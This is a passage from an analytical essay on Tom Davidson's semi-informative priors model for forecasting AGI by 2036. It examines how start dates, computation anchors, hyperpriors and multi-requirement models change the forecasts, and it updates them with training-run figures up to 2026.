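The starting stock affects the forecast less than the start date does. With the first-trial probability unchanged, a stock of 10 researcher-years in 1956 would lower the central forecast from 8.0% to 7.2%, and a stock of 1 would lower it to 6.6%.

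The growth rates are rough. Davidson found growth of between 3% and 21% a year, depending on whether he looked at publications, conference attendance or estimates of the number of researchers. He preferred 11.4%, the average growth in peer-reviewed papers over twenty years. Typical growth is also hard to settle, because an average for all American research gives large, slow fields more weight than small, fast ones. If typical growth is 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the central forecast drops to 5.1% from 1956 and 5.9% from 2000, and the start date matters much less again.

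Growth may also have been slower in the past, but this has little effect on the forecast, as a note in the Open Philanthropy edition of the report explains. Suppose the number of researchers grew at 11% until 2020 and at 16% afterwards. There are fewer failed trials than with 16% throughout, but also fewer future trials, because the total work done takes years to catch up with the faster growth in researchers. Having fewer failures raises the forecast, and having fewer future trials lowers it by nearly as much.

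Davidson kept his central and high estimates for research effort at 8% and 15% even after considering late starts. He reasoned that using 0.5 virtual successes would lower them to about 6% and 9%, roughly offsetting the rise from a 2000 start. This works for the central estimate but is less convincing for the high one, where the late start adds ten percentage points and the change in virtual successes removes six.

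If researcher-years have kept growing at the same rates and nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, the central forecast for 2036 is 5.0% with a 1956 start date and 6.4% with a 2000 start date. The high forecasts are 9.3% and 16%, respectively.

### Counting computation

For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system, so only a system that breaks the record adds trials. Computation is measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. Davidson would rather have used the total computation in all AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

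A tenfold rise contains 231 trials. The formula gives the same answer in any unit, so it is easier to count in powers of ten and set B, n and m accordingly.

This count also needs a starting amount above zero, and Davidson uses the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. He estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3×10^23 operations and cost $4.6 million, and he assumes that the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude since 1956. On these figures, $1 bought about 650,000 operations in 1956, which the IBM 701 could do in less than a minute. Training GPT-3 took 17.7 orders of magnitude more computation. The choice of $1 is arbitrary, but starting from $10 or $100 would raise the forecast by only one or two percentage points.

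Davidson assumes that the price will fall by another two powers of ten by 2036. He assumes that the largest training run will then cost $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. (One table of aggressive results has "$100 million" in its heading, but its numbers fit only $100 billion.) The largest run in 2036 would therefore use either 3.3 or 6.3 powers of ten more computation than GPT-3.

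### The evolutionary and lifetime anchors

Choosing B requires some idea of how much computation AGI might need. Davidson uses two reference points from biology, which he calls anchors, and a third to set a late start date. He doesn't literally believe the hypotheses behind any of the three, but includes them because their results are broadly similar to those of his other methods.

The late start comes from the brain debugging hypothesis and is the amount of computation needed to run a brain-scale system for two weeks. At 10^15 operations a second, the estimate behind the 2000 start for calendar years, a two-week run (about 10^6 seconds) takes about 10^21 operations. GPT-3 used about 300 times that amount, so only 2.5 tenfold increases in computation had failed to produce AGI by 2020.

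The evolutionary anchor combines this start with the computation that took place in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated it at 10^41 operations. Davidson assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a project uses that much. B is therefore the gap between 10^21 and 10^41, or 20 powers of ten, and the forecasts for 2036 are:

conservative spending: 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 3.3/25.8 = 13%

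aggressive spending: 6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3) = 6.3/28.8 = 22%.

The lifetime anchor assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 10^24 operations, roughly what a brain performs in its first thirty years (10^15 per second for about 10^9 seconds). Davidson starts counting from the computation $1 bought in 1956, so B is about 18. He gets 8.9% with conservative spending and 16% with aggressive spending.

The anchor that requires 10^17 times as much computation gives the higher forecast because of its start date. GPT-3 had nearly reached the lifetime anchor's halfway point, so almost 18 orders of magnitude of failure count heavily against early success. The evolutionary anchor includes only 2.5 of them.

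Davidson doesn't combine the lifetime median with the late start, partly because the two ideas conflict. Someone who takes a human lifetime as a guide should allow that AGI might need much less computation than a brain, but the brain debugging hypothesis rules that out. The combination also gives a 50% chance of success within just a thousandfold increase in computation. The formula then gives a 38% or 53% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending, and Davidson considers such confidence unreasonable when the hypotheses are so speculative.

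### Separating the start date from the anchors

Davidson illustrates the effect of a late start by comparing the two anchors, which average about 12% and 17% over his spending assumptions. But the anchors also have different medians, so a cleaner test is to hold B constant and change only the start.

His other method of choosing B gives two more values to try. It combines the first-trial probability for research effort with an estimate of how many doublings of computation are equivalent to one doubling of total research. OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 doublings, and total research roughly doubled once in the same period, so Davidson favours a ratio of 5, though he also tries 1 and 10. With a probability of 1/300 per typical calendar year, a ratio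 of 5 makes B about 27 powers of ten, and a ratio of 1 makes it about 5.5.

The table gives the forecasts for 2036 with aggressive spending, as of the end of 2020, calculated from Davidson's inputs.

| How B was chosen | B, in powers of ten | Start at $1 in 1956 | Start at 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research comparison, ratio of 1 | 5.5 | 22% | 44% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 20 | 14% | 22% |
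| Research comparison, ratio of 5 | 27 | 12% | 18% |

Even with the most pessimistic of these values, the late start raises the forecast by over 40%. For calendar years at 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised it by only 13%. The effect is larger here because moving the start to 10^21 removes more of the record relative to B. It removes 15 powers of ten when B is between 5.5 and 27, compared with 44 years when B is 299 years.

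The late start depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation. But if the evolutionary median stayed at 10^41, the 22% would rise to 26% if that estimate were a hundred times higher and fall to 19% if it were a hundred times lower. The bigger uncertainty is whether any such threshold exists.

### A distribution with an end-point

In Davidson's model, a forecaster can't easily give AGI more than an even chance by the time a project has used as much computation as the whole of evolution, though that may seem strangely low. To be nearly sure of success by some distant point, the forecaster must put most of the probability close to the start. For example, to be 90% confident of success within twenty powers of ten, B has to be about 2.2, which means even odds within the first 2.2 powers of ten.

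For people with an end-point in mind, Davidson suggests a log-uniform distribution, which gives each power of ten in a range the same initial probability. He sets aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than 10^41 operations and spreads the other 80% evenly over the twenty powers of ten from 10^21 to 10^41, so each gets 4%. As projects pass through the lower part of the range without success, its probability shifts to the remaining possibilities, so the chance of success in the next power of ten rises, whereas in the evolutionary model it falls.

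| Powers of ten failed since 10^21 | Chance for the next one, evolutionary anchor | Chance for the next one, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 (2020) | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 5.7 | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 2.5% | 17% |

Failure affects the two models' forecasts differently because the models involve different kinds of uncertainty. In the evolutionary model, each failure is a reason to think that AGI is harder than it seemed. In the log-uniform model, the forecaster already knows roughly the most that AGI could require, so each failure leaves fewer possibilities below that limit.

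For 2036, the log-uniform model gives 15% with conservative spending and about 28% with aggressive spending (29% in Davidson's table). Davidson assumes that 2.7 powers of ten have failed, rather than 2.5, which makes almost no difference.

The start date also has less influence. If the forecaster were certain of success by 10^41 operations, it would have none, because after failure up to GPT-3's level the remaining probability would be spread evenly between that level and 10^41 wherever the range began. It has a small effect because the forecaster sets aside 20% for the possibility that 10^41 is not enough. Spreading the other 80% from $1 of computation in 1956, instead of from 10^21 operations, lowers the aggressive forecast from 28% to 24%. The forecast now depends mostly on the end-point, and 10^41 is at least as speculative as any proposed start.

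Davidson gives equal weight to four models: the evolutionary anchor, the lifetime anchor, the log-uniform model and the research comparison with a ratio of 5. Two of them have a late start date. He also weights the two spending assumptions equally. The average probability of AGI by 2036 is 15% when trials are computation, compared with 8% when they are research effort and 4% when they are calendar years.

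### Training runs since 2020

The late start at 10^21 operations looked very recent in 2020, but developers have since trained models with far more computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 operations before June 2027. As of September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5×10^26 operations.

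At that level, 5.7 powers of ten have failed since the late start, more than twice as many as in 2020. Davidson's aggressive assumption takes computation to about 6×10^29 operations in 2036, so 3.1 powers of ten remain. Putting the new figures into his formula, with no AGI before the end of 2026, gives

3.1/(20 + 5.7 + 3.1) = 3.1/28.8 = 11%,

half the original 22%. This is simple arithmetic on Davidson's inputs and not a forecast that he has published.

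The forecast falls mostly because fewer trials are left, since developers have already gone through half of the growth that Davidson allowed for up to 2036. Learning from failure has a small effect. If another 6.3 powers of ten of growth still lay ahead, the forecast would be 20%, only slightly below the original.

The late start protects the forecast less than it used to. With B at 20, counting from $1 in 1956 would have cut the chance of success from the next small increase in computation by 47% by 2020, while counting from 10^21 cut it by only 11%. At the end of 2026, the reductions are 51% and 22%. The late start therefore avoided about three-quarters of the reduction in 2020 and now avoids a little over half.

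The same calculation lowers the log-uniform forecast with aggressive spending from 28% to 16%, even though the chance for each remaining power of ten has risen. The average forecast with aggressive spending across all four models falls from 20% to about 10%.

Davidson's conservative assumption is no longer much use. It implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 6.5×10^26 operations, barely more than Grok 4 used, and would bring the evolutionary forecast below 0.5% simply because almost no trials would be left. Training costs have also exceeded the assumption. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates and finds that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

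The aggressive assumption now looks less extreme. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers all of the company's activities, so a single training run costs far less, but Epoch AI also found that the spending was growing fourfold a year.

If the largest training run started at Grok 4's level at the end of 2026 and grew fivefold a year, it would reach Davidson's aggressive figure in under four and a half years, around spring 2031. But Epoch AI says growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

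| Growth in the largest run from the end of 2026 to 2036 | Powers of ten to come | Evolutionary forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's aggressive assumption, about twofold a year | 3.1 | 11% |
| Fivefold a year, less a third of the growth in powers of ten | 4.7 | 15% |
| Fivefold a year | 7.0 | 21% |

The last row is hard to believe because, if the price of computation falls only as fast as Davidson assumed, a training run in 2036 would have to cost more than $100 trillion, about the world's annual economic output. But the table shows how much the forecast depends on future computation. With a 10^21 start, moving from twofold to fivefold growth now changes the forecast by about ten percentage points, while using a 1956 start with B still at 20 would lower the 11% to 7%.

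Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, so the largest run so far may have used more computation than Grok 4's. If someone has used ten times as much computation as Grok 4 without producing AGI, the late-start count rises to 6.7 powers of ten and the aggressive forecast falls from 11% to about 7%.

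## Uncertain and gradual start dates

A forecaster who can't decide between 1956 and 2000 can use both. Davidson calls one complete choice of his four inputs an update rule. The forecaster assigns weights to several update rules, including at least one for each start date, then revises the weights according to how probable each rule made the record of failures. Statisticians call such a set of weights a hyperprior.

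### Two start dates at once

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two rules that differ only in their start date. Both use calendar years, one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100, so B is 99 and the chance of n failures in a row is B/(B+n). For the years up to the end of 2020, that gives

start in 1956: 99/(99+64) = 61%

start in 2000: 99/(99+20) = 83%.

By Bayes' theorem, the new weights are proportional to these probabilities. The 1956 rule's weight drops to 0.61/(0.61+0.83), or 42%, and the 2000 rule's weight rises to 58%. Their forecasts for 2036 are 8.9% and 11.9%, so the combined forecast is 0.42 × 8.9% + 0.58 × 11.9%, or 10.6%. Equal weights would have given 10.4%.

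Failure to build AGI has therefore shifted weight towards the later start, but only because of the years before 2000. At the end of 2000, the later rule had a weight of 59%. Since then, its annual probability of AGI has been higher than the 1956 rule's, so each further year of failure slightly lowers its weight. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, the later rule's weight will be 57% and the combined forecast for 2036 will be 6.6%. After many more centuries of failure, the weights would return almost to 50% each.

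Spreading the initial weight evenly over all 45 years from 1956 to 2000, instead of using only two dates, hardly changes the forecast, giving 10.3% as of 2020. The combined figure always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts of the separate rules. That range is worth stating too, because the combined figure alone doesn't show how far the rules disagree.

### Why the weights have to change

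Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictory forecasts.

His example is a button that may make a sound. On one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and on the other, the button never makes one. Someone who gives each theory a 50% probability should put the chance of three silent presses at 50% + 50% × 1/8, or 56%. If they instead calculate press by press and keep both theories at 50% throughout, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, and the chance of three silences is 0.75³, or 42%. Anyone who bets on both figures can lose money whatever the button does. Updating the probabilities of the theories after each silence removes the contradiction. The chance of a sound then falls from 1/4 to 1/6 to 1/10, and the chance of three silences is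 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10, or 56%.

The same argument applies to uncertainty about the first-trial probability, but the revision lowers the forecast. With a 1956 start and equal initial weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the failures up to 2020 change the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%. The forecast for 2036 is then 5.4%, instead of the 9.5% that equal weights would give. Past failure is more probable with either a late start or a low first-trial probability, but a late start raises the probability of success by 2036, while a low first-trial probability reduces it.

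Most forecasters are unsure about both the start date and the first-trial probability. Suppose one gives equal weight to the four combinations of start date (1956 or 2000) and first-trial probability (1/100 or 1/1000). Revising the weights lowers the forecast from 6.0% to 5.4%. The weight on the 2000 start rises to 54%, but the weight on 1/1000 rises further, to 57%.

Uncertainty about what AGI resembles also affects how much the start date matters. Davidson credits two reviewers of his report, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with linking the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If AGI might belong to any of several classes that differ greatly in difficulty, a forecaster should be less sure at the outset how difficult it is and use fewer virtual successes. Each failure then changes the forecast more, so the choice of start date matters more.

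### What a late start has to claim

The calculation for 2000 makes the strong assumption that AGI was certain not to be developed from 1956 to 2000, which is correct only if success in those years was impossible or very nearly so. Davidson's definition of a start date requires only that earlier failures be nearly uninformative.

Suppose researchers could have built AGI with the methods they used before 2000, starting from a chance of 1/100 in 1956, but the difficulty of those methods had nothing to do with the difficulty of today's. The early failures are then uninformative about the future, so the forecaster starts again in 2000 with a fresh 1/100. The early failures still count against this view, because it gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving before 2000. Its probability of no AGI by 2020 was only 69% × 83%, or 58%, slightly below the 61% under the ordinary 1956 rule. If the two views start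 with equal weight, the weight on this one falls to 49%. It would rise to 58% if only the failures since 2000 counted.

| First-trial probability | Weight on 2000 if success was impossible before then | Combined forecast for 2036 | Weight on 2000 if the early years were only uninformative | Combined forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 53% | 4.5% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 1/100 | 58% | 10.6% | 49% | 10.4% |
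| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 76% | 38% | 6% | 21% |

The weight a late start date should get therefore depends on the reason for choosing it. Someone who says that AGI needs brain-scale computing can claim that earlier attempts were certain to fail, but someone who starts in 2012 because deep learning was a new method usually can't, since the older methods might have worked. The two cases give the same forecast at a first-trial probability of 1/300, but under Laplace's rule one forecast is nearly twice the other.

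The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the beginning, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. Davidson lists the start date among his main inputs at the beginning. He says outright that success before the start date was impossible under the brain debugging hypothesis, but readers have to work out for themselves whether he means the same for the 2000 start date.

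A rule that makes early success impossible may have another, unfair advantage, because anyone can invent such a rule after the failures have happened, and the later its start date, the more of the record it fits perfectly. To prevent this, the forecaster has to set the initial weights without using the record. In 1956 that would have meant estimating how likely it was that computers needed to become billions of times faster before anyone could succeed. McCarthy and his colleagues thought machine capacity was not the main obstacle, so an initial weight of 50% on 2000 is probably too high. An initial weight of 10% rises to only 13% by 2020, and the forecast at 1/100 is then 9.3%.

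### Low, central and high estimates

Davidson combines his update rules in three ways, which give probabilities of about 1%, 8% and 18% for AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. Each successive estimate gives more weight to late start dates, but also to nearly every other assumption that favours early AGI.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start dates | 1956 only | 85% early, 15% late | 20% early, 80% late |
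| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
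| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

The 15% in the central estimate is not a weight on 2000. It belongs entirely to the evolutionary anchor, which starts counting at 10^21 operations. In the high estimate, the rules for calendar years and research effort do start in 2000, with a combined weight of 50%, and the evolutionary anchor adds another 20%. The remaining weight is 20% on early starts for computation and 10% on AGI being impossible, so the "80%" is approximate. (A second table of inputs gives 11% growth in research effort for the high estimate, but the 18% result fits 16%.)

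The next table shows how much of the gap comes from the start date. It applies the formula to the same weights and moves the start for calendar years and research effort, but leaves computation unchanged.

| Start for calendar years and research effort | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 14% |
| 2000 | 1.4% | 8.1% | 18% |

The start date has almost no effect on the low estimate and adds less than one percentage point to the central one. Davidson reports a rise of only 0.1 points in the central estimate, from 7.3% to 7.4%, which is less than his formula gives. The start date adds about four points to the high estimate. If the evolutionary anchor also counted from $1 of computation in 1956, with B still at 20 powers of ten, the high estimate would fall further, to about 11%. Late starts explain a good part of the high figure, but the other inputs alone would still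 put it above the central estimate.

He considers the low and high estimates quite extreme because each shifts several independent inputs in the same direction. He says he set the weights by intuition.

The same inputs give 0.8%, 3.1% and 9.9% for 2036 if there is no AGI before the end of 2026 and Grok 4, at 5×10^26 operations, is the largest training run so far. The central figure is low partly because its $1 billion spending limit allows only a thirteenfold increase over Grok 4. Raising the limit to $100 billion increases the figure to 4.6%.

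### If AGI may be impossible

Under an update rule with one virtual success, AGI is certain to arrive eventually if trials continue forever. Davidson therefore gives some weight to the possibility that nobody can ever build it. If nobody can, every trial will fail, so each year without AGI shifts weight to this possibility from rules that gave AGI a good chance. A late start date limits the shift because it removes many of the years in which those rules would have predicted success.

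If the initial weight on impossibility is 20%, the figures at the end of 2020 are as follows.

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility, start in 1956 | AGI by 2036 | Weight on impossibility, start in 2000 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 21% | 3.8% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 23% | 9.1% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 26% | 14% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 45% | 20% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 1.1% | 84% | 6.9% |

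With a 1956 start date, raising the first-trial probability beyond about 1/50 lowers the forecast, because the more confident someone was of early success, the more strongly the failures suggest that success is impossible. Davidson finds a shift toward impossibility as large as the one for 1/10 implausible, and treats this as a strong reason to choose a first-trial probability below 1/20. The argument is weaker with a 2000 start date. At 1/20, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 34% with a 2000 start, compared with 52% with a 1956 start.

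A later start date can raise a forecast of AGI by 2036, but a start after 2036 has the same effect as assuming AGI is impossible. It makes all the failures so far certain and gives AGI no chance before the target year. Anyone who starts in 2000 because they think earlier computers were too weak has reason to consider such a late start, since today's computers may also be too weak. If a forecaster who uses 1/100 gives equal initial weight to starts in 1956, 2000 and 2040, the forecast as of 2020 is 6.3%, compared with 8.9% from 1956 alone.

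### Inventions without a first trial

Under every rule with a fixed start date, the chance of AGI is zero, or ignored, until that date, and then it is immediately as high as it will ever be. Few inventions happen that way. Humphry Davy made a strip of metal glow with electricity in the early nineteenth century, and inventors were patenting electric lamps by the 1840s, but the lamps were expensive or soon burned out. Thomas Edison's team made a durable one in 1879. The chance of success rose gradually over those decades as batteries, vacuum pumps and materials improved, and no year stands out as the first trial.

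A constant chance of success describes a short period of work better than a long one. Edison's team tested thousands of plant fibres for the filament without knowing which would last, so one test was about as promising as the next. A constant chance describes the whole period from Davy onwards poorly, and it may describe AI from 1956 just as poorly.

Starting a few years later is a rough fix that changes the forecast little. Counting from 1966 raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.3% at a first-trial probability of 1/300 and from 8.9% to 9.5% at 1/100. Davidson admits that this fix isn't fully satisfactory, because the chance would rise smoothly rather than jump from zero to its full value in 1966.

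### Several requirements

Davidson produces a smooth rise by supposing that AGI has several independent requirements, such as human-level vision, planning and social skills, and that researchers must meet all of them. He models each requirement the way he previously modelled AGI as a whole. If researchers have an even chance of meeting each requirement within b years, their chance of meeting any one of them within t years is t/(b+t), and their chance of meeting all K is (t/(b+t))^K.

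The comparison with the simple model is fair only if something stays fixed. He keeps the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25%, the figure that goes with a first-trial probability of 1/300. With two requirements, each then needs a first-year chance of about 1/100, so b is 99. The chance of meeting both is (64/163)^2, or 15.4%, by the end of 2020 and (80/179)^2, or 20.0%, by the end of 2036. Given that AGI hasn't arrived by 2020, the forecast for 2036 is

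(20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 5.4%.

If AGI has not arrived in any earlier year, the chance that it arrives in a given year is 4.2% with one requirement and 6.9% with a hundred.

| Year of research | One requirement | Two requirements | A hundred requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.33% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 10th | 0.32% | 0.15% | 0.0002% |
| 25th | 0.31% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| 50th | 0.29% | 0.34% | 0.37% |
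| 65th (2021) | 0.27% | 0.35% | 0.44% |
| 100th | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.46% |

This gives AI research a gradual start without anyone having to choose a year. On the hundred-requirement model, AGI's absence during the first 25 years provides almost no evidence, because it had only a 0.4% chance of arriving in that time, compared with 7.7% on the simple model. The forecast for 2036 rises because the early years had so little chance of success that most of the fixed 25% chance of AGI by 2056 has to fall in later years. A simple model with a late start can raise the forecast in the same way if it keeps that 25% chance. It would have to start in the mid-1970s to match the two-requirement model and in the early 1990s to match the hundred-requirement model.

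A later start date can lower the forecast when the model includes several requirements for AGI. In the simple model, a later start with the same first-trial probability always raises the forecast, because it removes failures. With two requirements, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 while keeping each requirement's first-year chance the same lowers the forecast from 5.4% to 4.4%. With a hundred requirements, the forecast falls from 6.9% to about 2.1%. The forecast falls because the later start also leaves out progress that people may have made on some of the requirements before 2000.

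Davidson's other model, in which researchers complete the steps in order, behaves similarly, but its yearly chance stays low for longer at the start. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after about fifty years.

In both models the forecaster doesn't know how many requirements remain. If the forecaster knows that several remain, the chance of AGI is much lower. Suppose each requirement had a 1/2 chance of being met in the first year, and people have failed for 64 years to meet those that remain. If one remains, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%, as under Laplace's rule. If two remain it is 4%, and if three remain it is 0.8%. The chance with three remaining would be the same if people had already met another 997, because the model treats success on one requirement as no evidence about the others. That is hard to believe, and Davidson calls the independence assumption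 fairly unrealistic.

### How much the shape of the curve matters

Davidson gives his most general defence in Appendix 12 of his report, where he expands on his reply that the inputs can describe the total time or effort AGI might take, without assuming any trials.

This works even for an invention whose chance is as far from constant as possible. Suppose that AGI is impossible until some unknown year and certain in that year. If the forecaster thinks the wait has a B/(B+n) chance of lasting more than n years, then after n years of failure the chance that it ends within another m years is

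1 − (B+n)/(B+n+m) = m/(B+n+m),

exactly the formula for repeated trials. A sharp threshold in the world is therefore compatible with a smooth forecast, as long as nobody knows where the threshold is. This answers the complaint that AGI has no identifiable first trial, although the formula still needs a date from which to measure the wait.

Davidson also argues that other reasonable probability curves would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two if they kept the same assumptions about AGI's difficulty, the response to failure and the growth in research inputs. He tested a curve that, as judged in 1956, gives every year from 1956 to 2036 the same probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gives 5.3% for 2036 instead of 4.2%, and with 1/100 it gives 16% instead of 8.9%. The models with several requirements cover curves that rise at first. A curve that made a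 particular period, such as 2020 to 2036, especially likely or unlikely could change the forecast more, but he thinks nobody in 1956 could have justified one.

Davidson says that this argument is not conclusive, and the factor of two depends on which prediction stays fixed. His comparison fixes the chance of AGI within a hundred years. If the forecaster instead fixes the chance within five hundred years, assuming a hundred requirements lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9% at a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 1.5% to 0.1% at 1/1000. Davidson acknowledges that such assumptions can produce a very low forecast. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that AGI is so hard and has so many separate parts, but reasonable to give the idea some weight, so he raises his weight on AGI being impossible.

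The defence is convincing for a forecaster who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived, because they can't tell whether the chance of success is rising. It doesn't help someone who can see which requirements people have already met. An inventor in 1870 who had watched electric lamps glow for a few hours and burn out could judge the prospects for a durable lamp from much more than the number of years without one.
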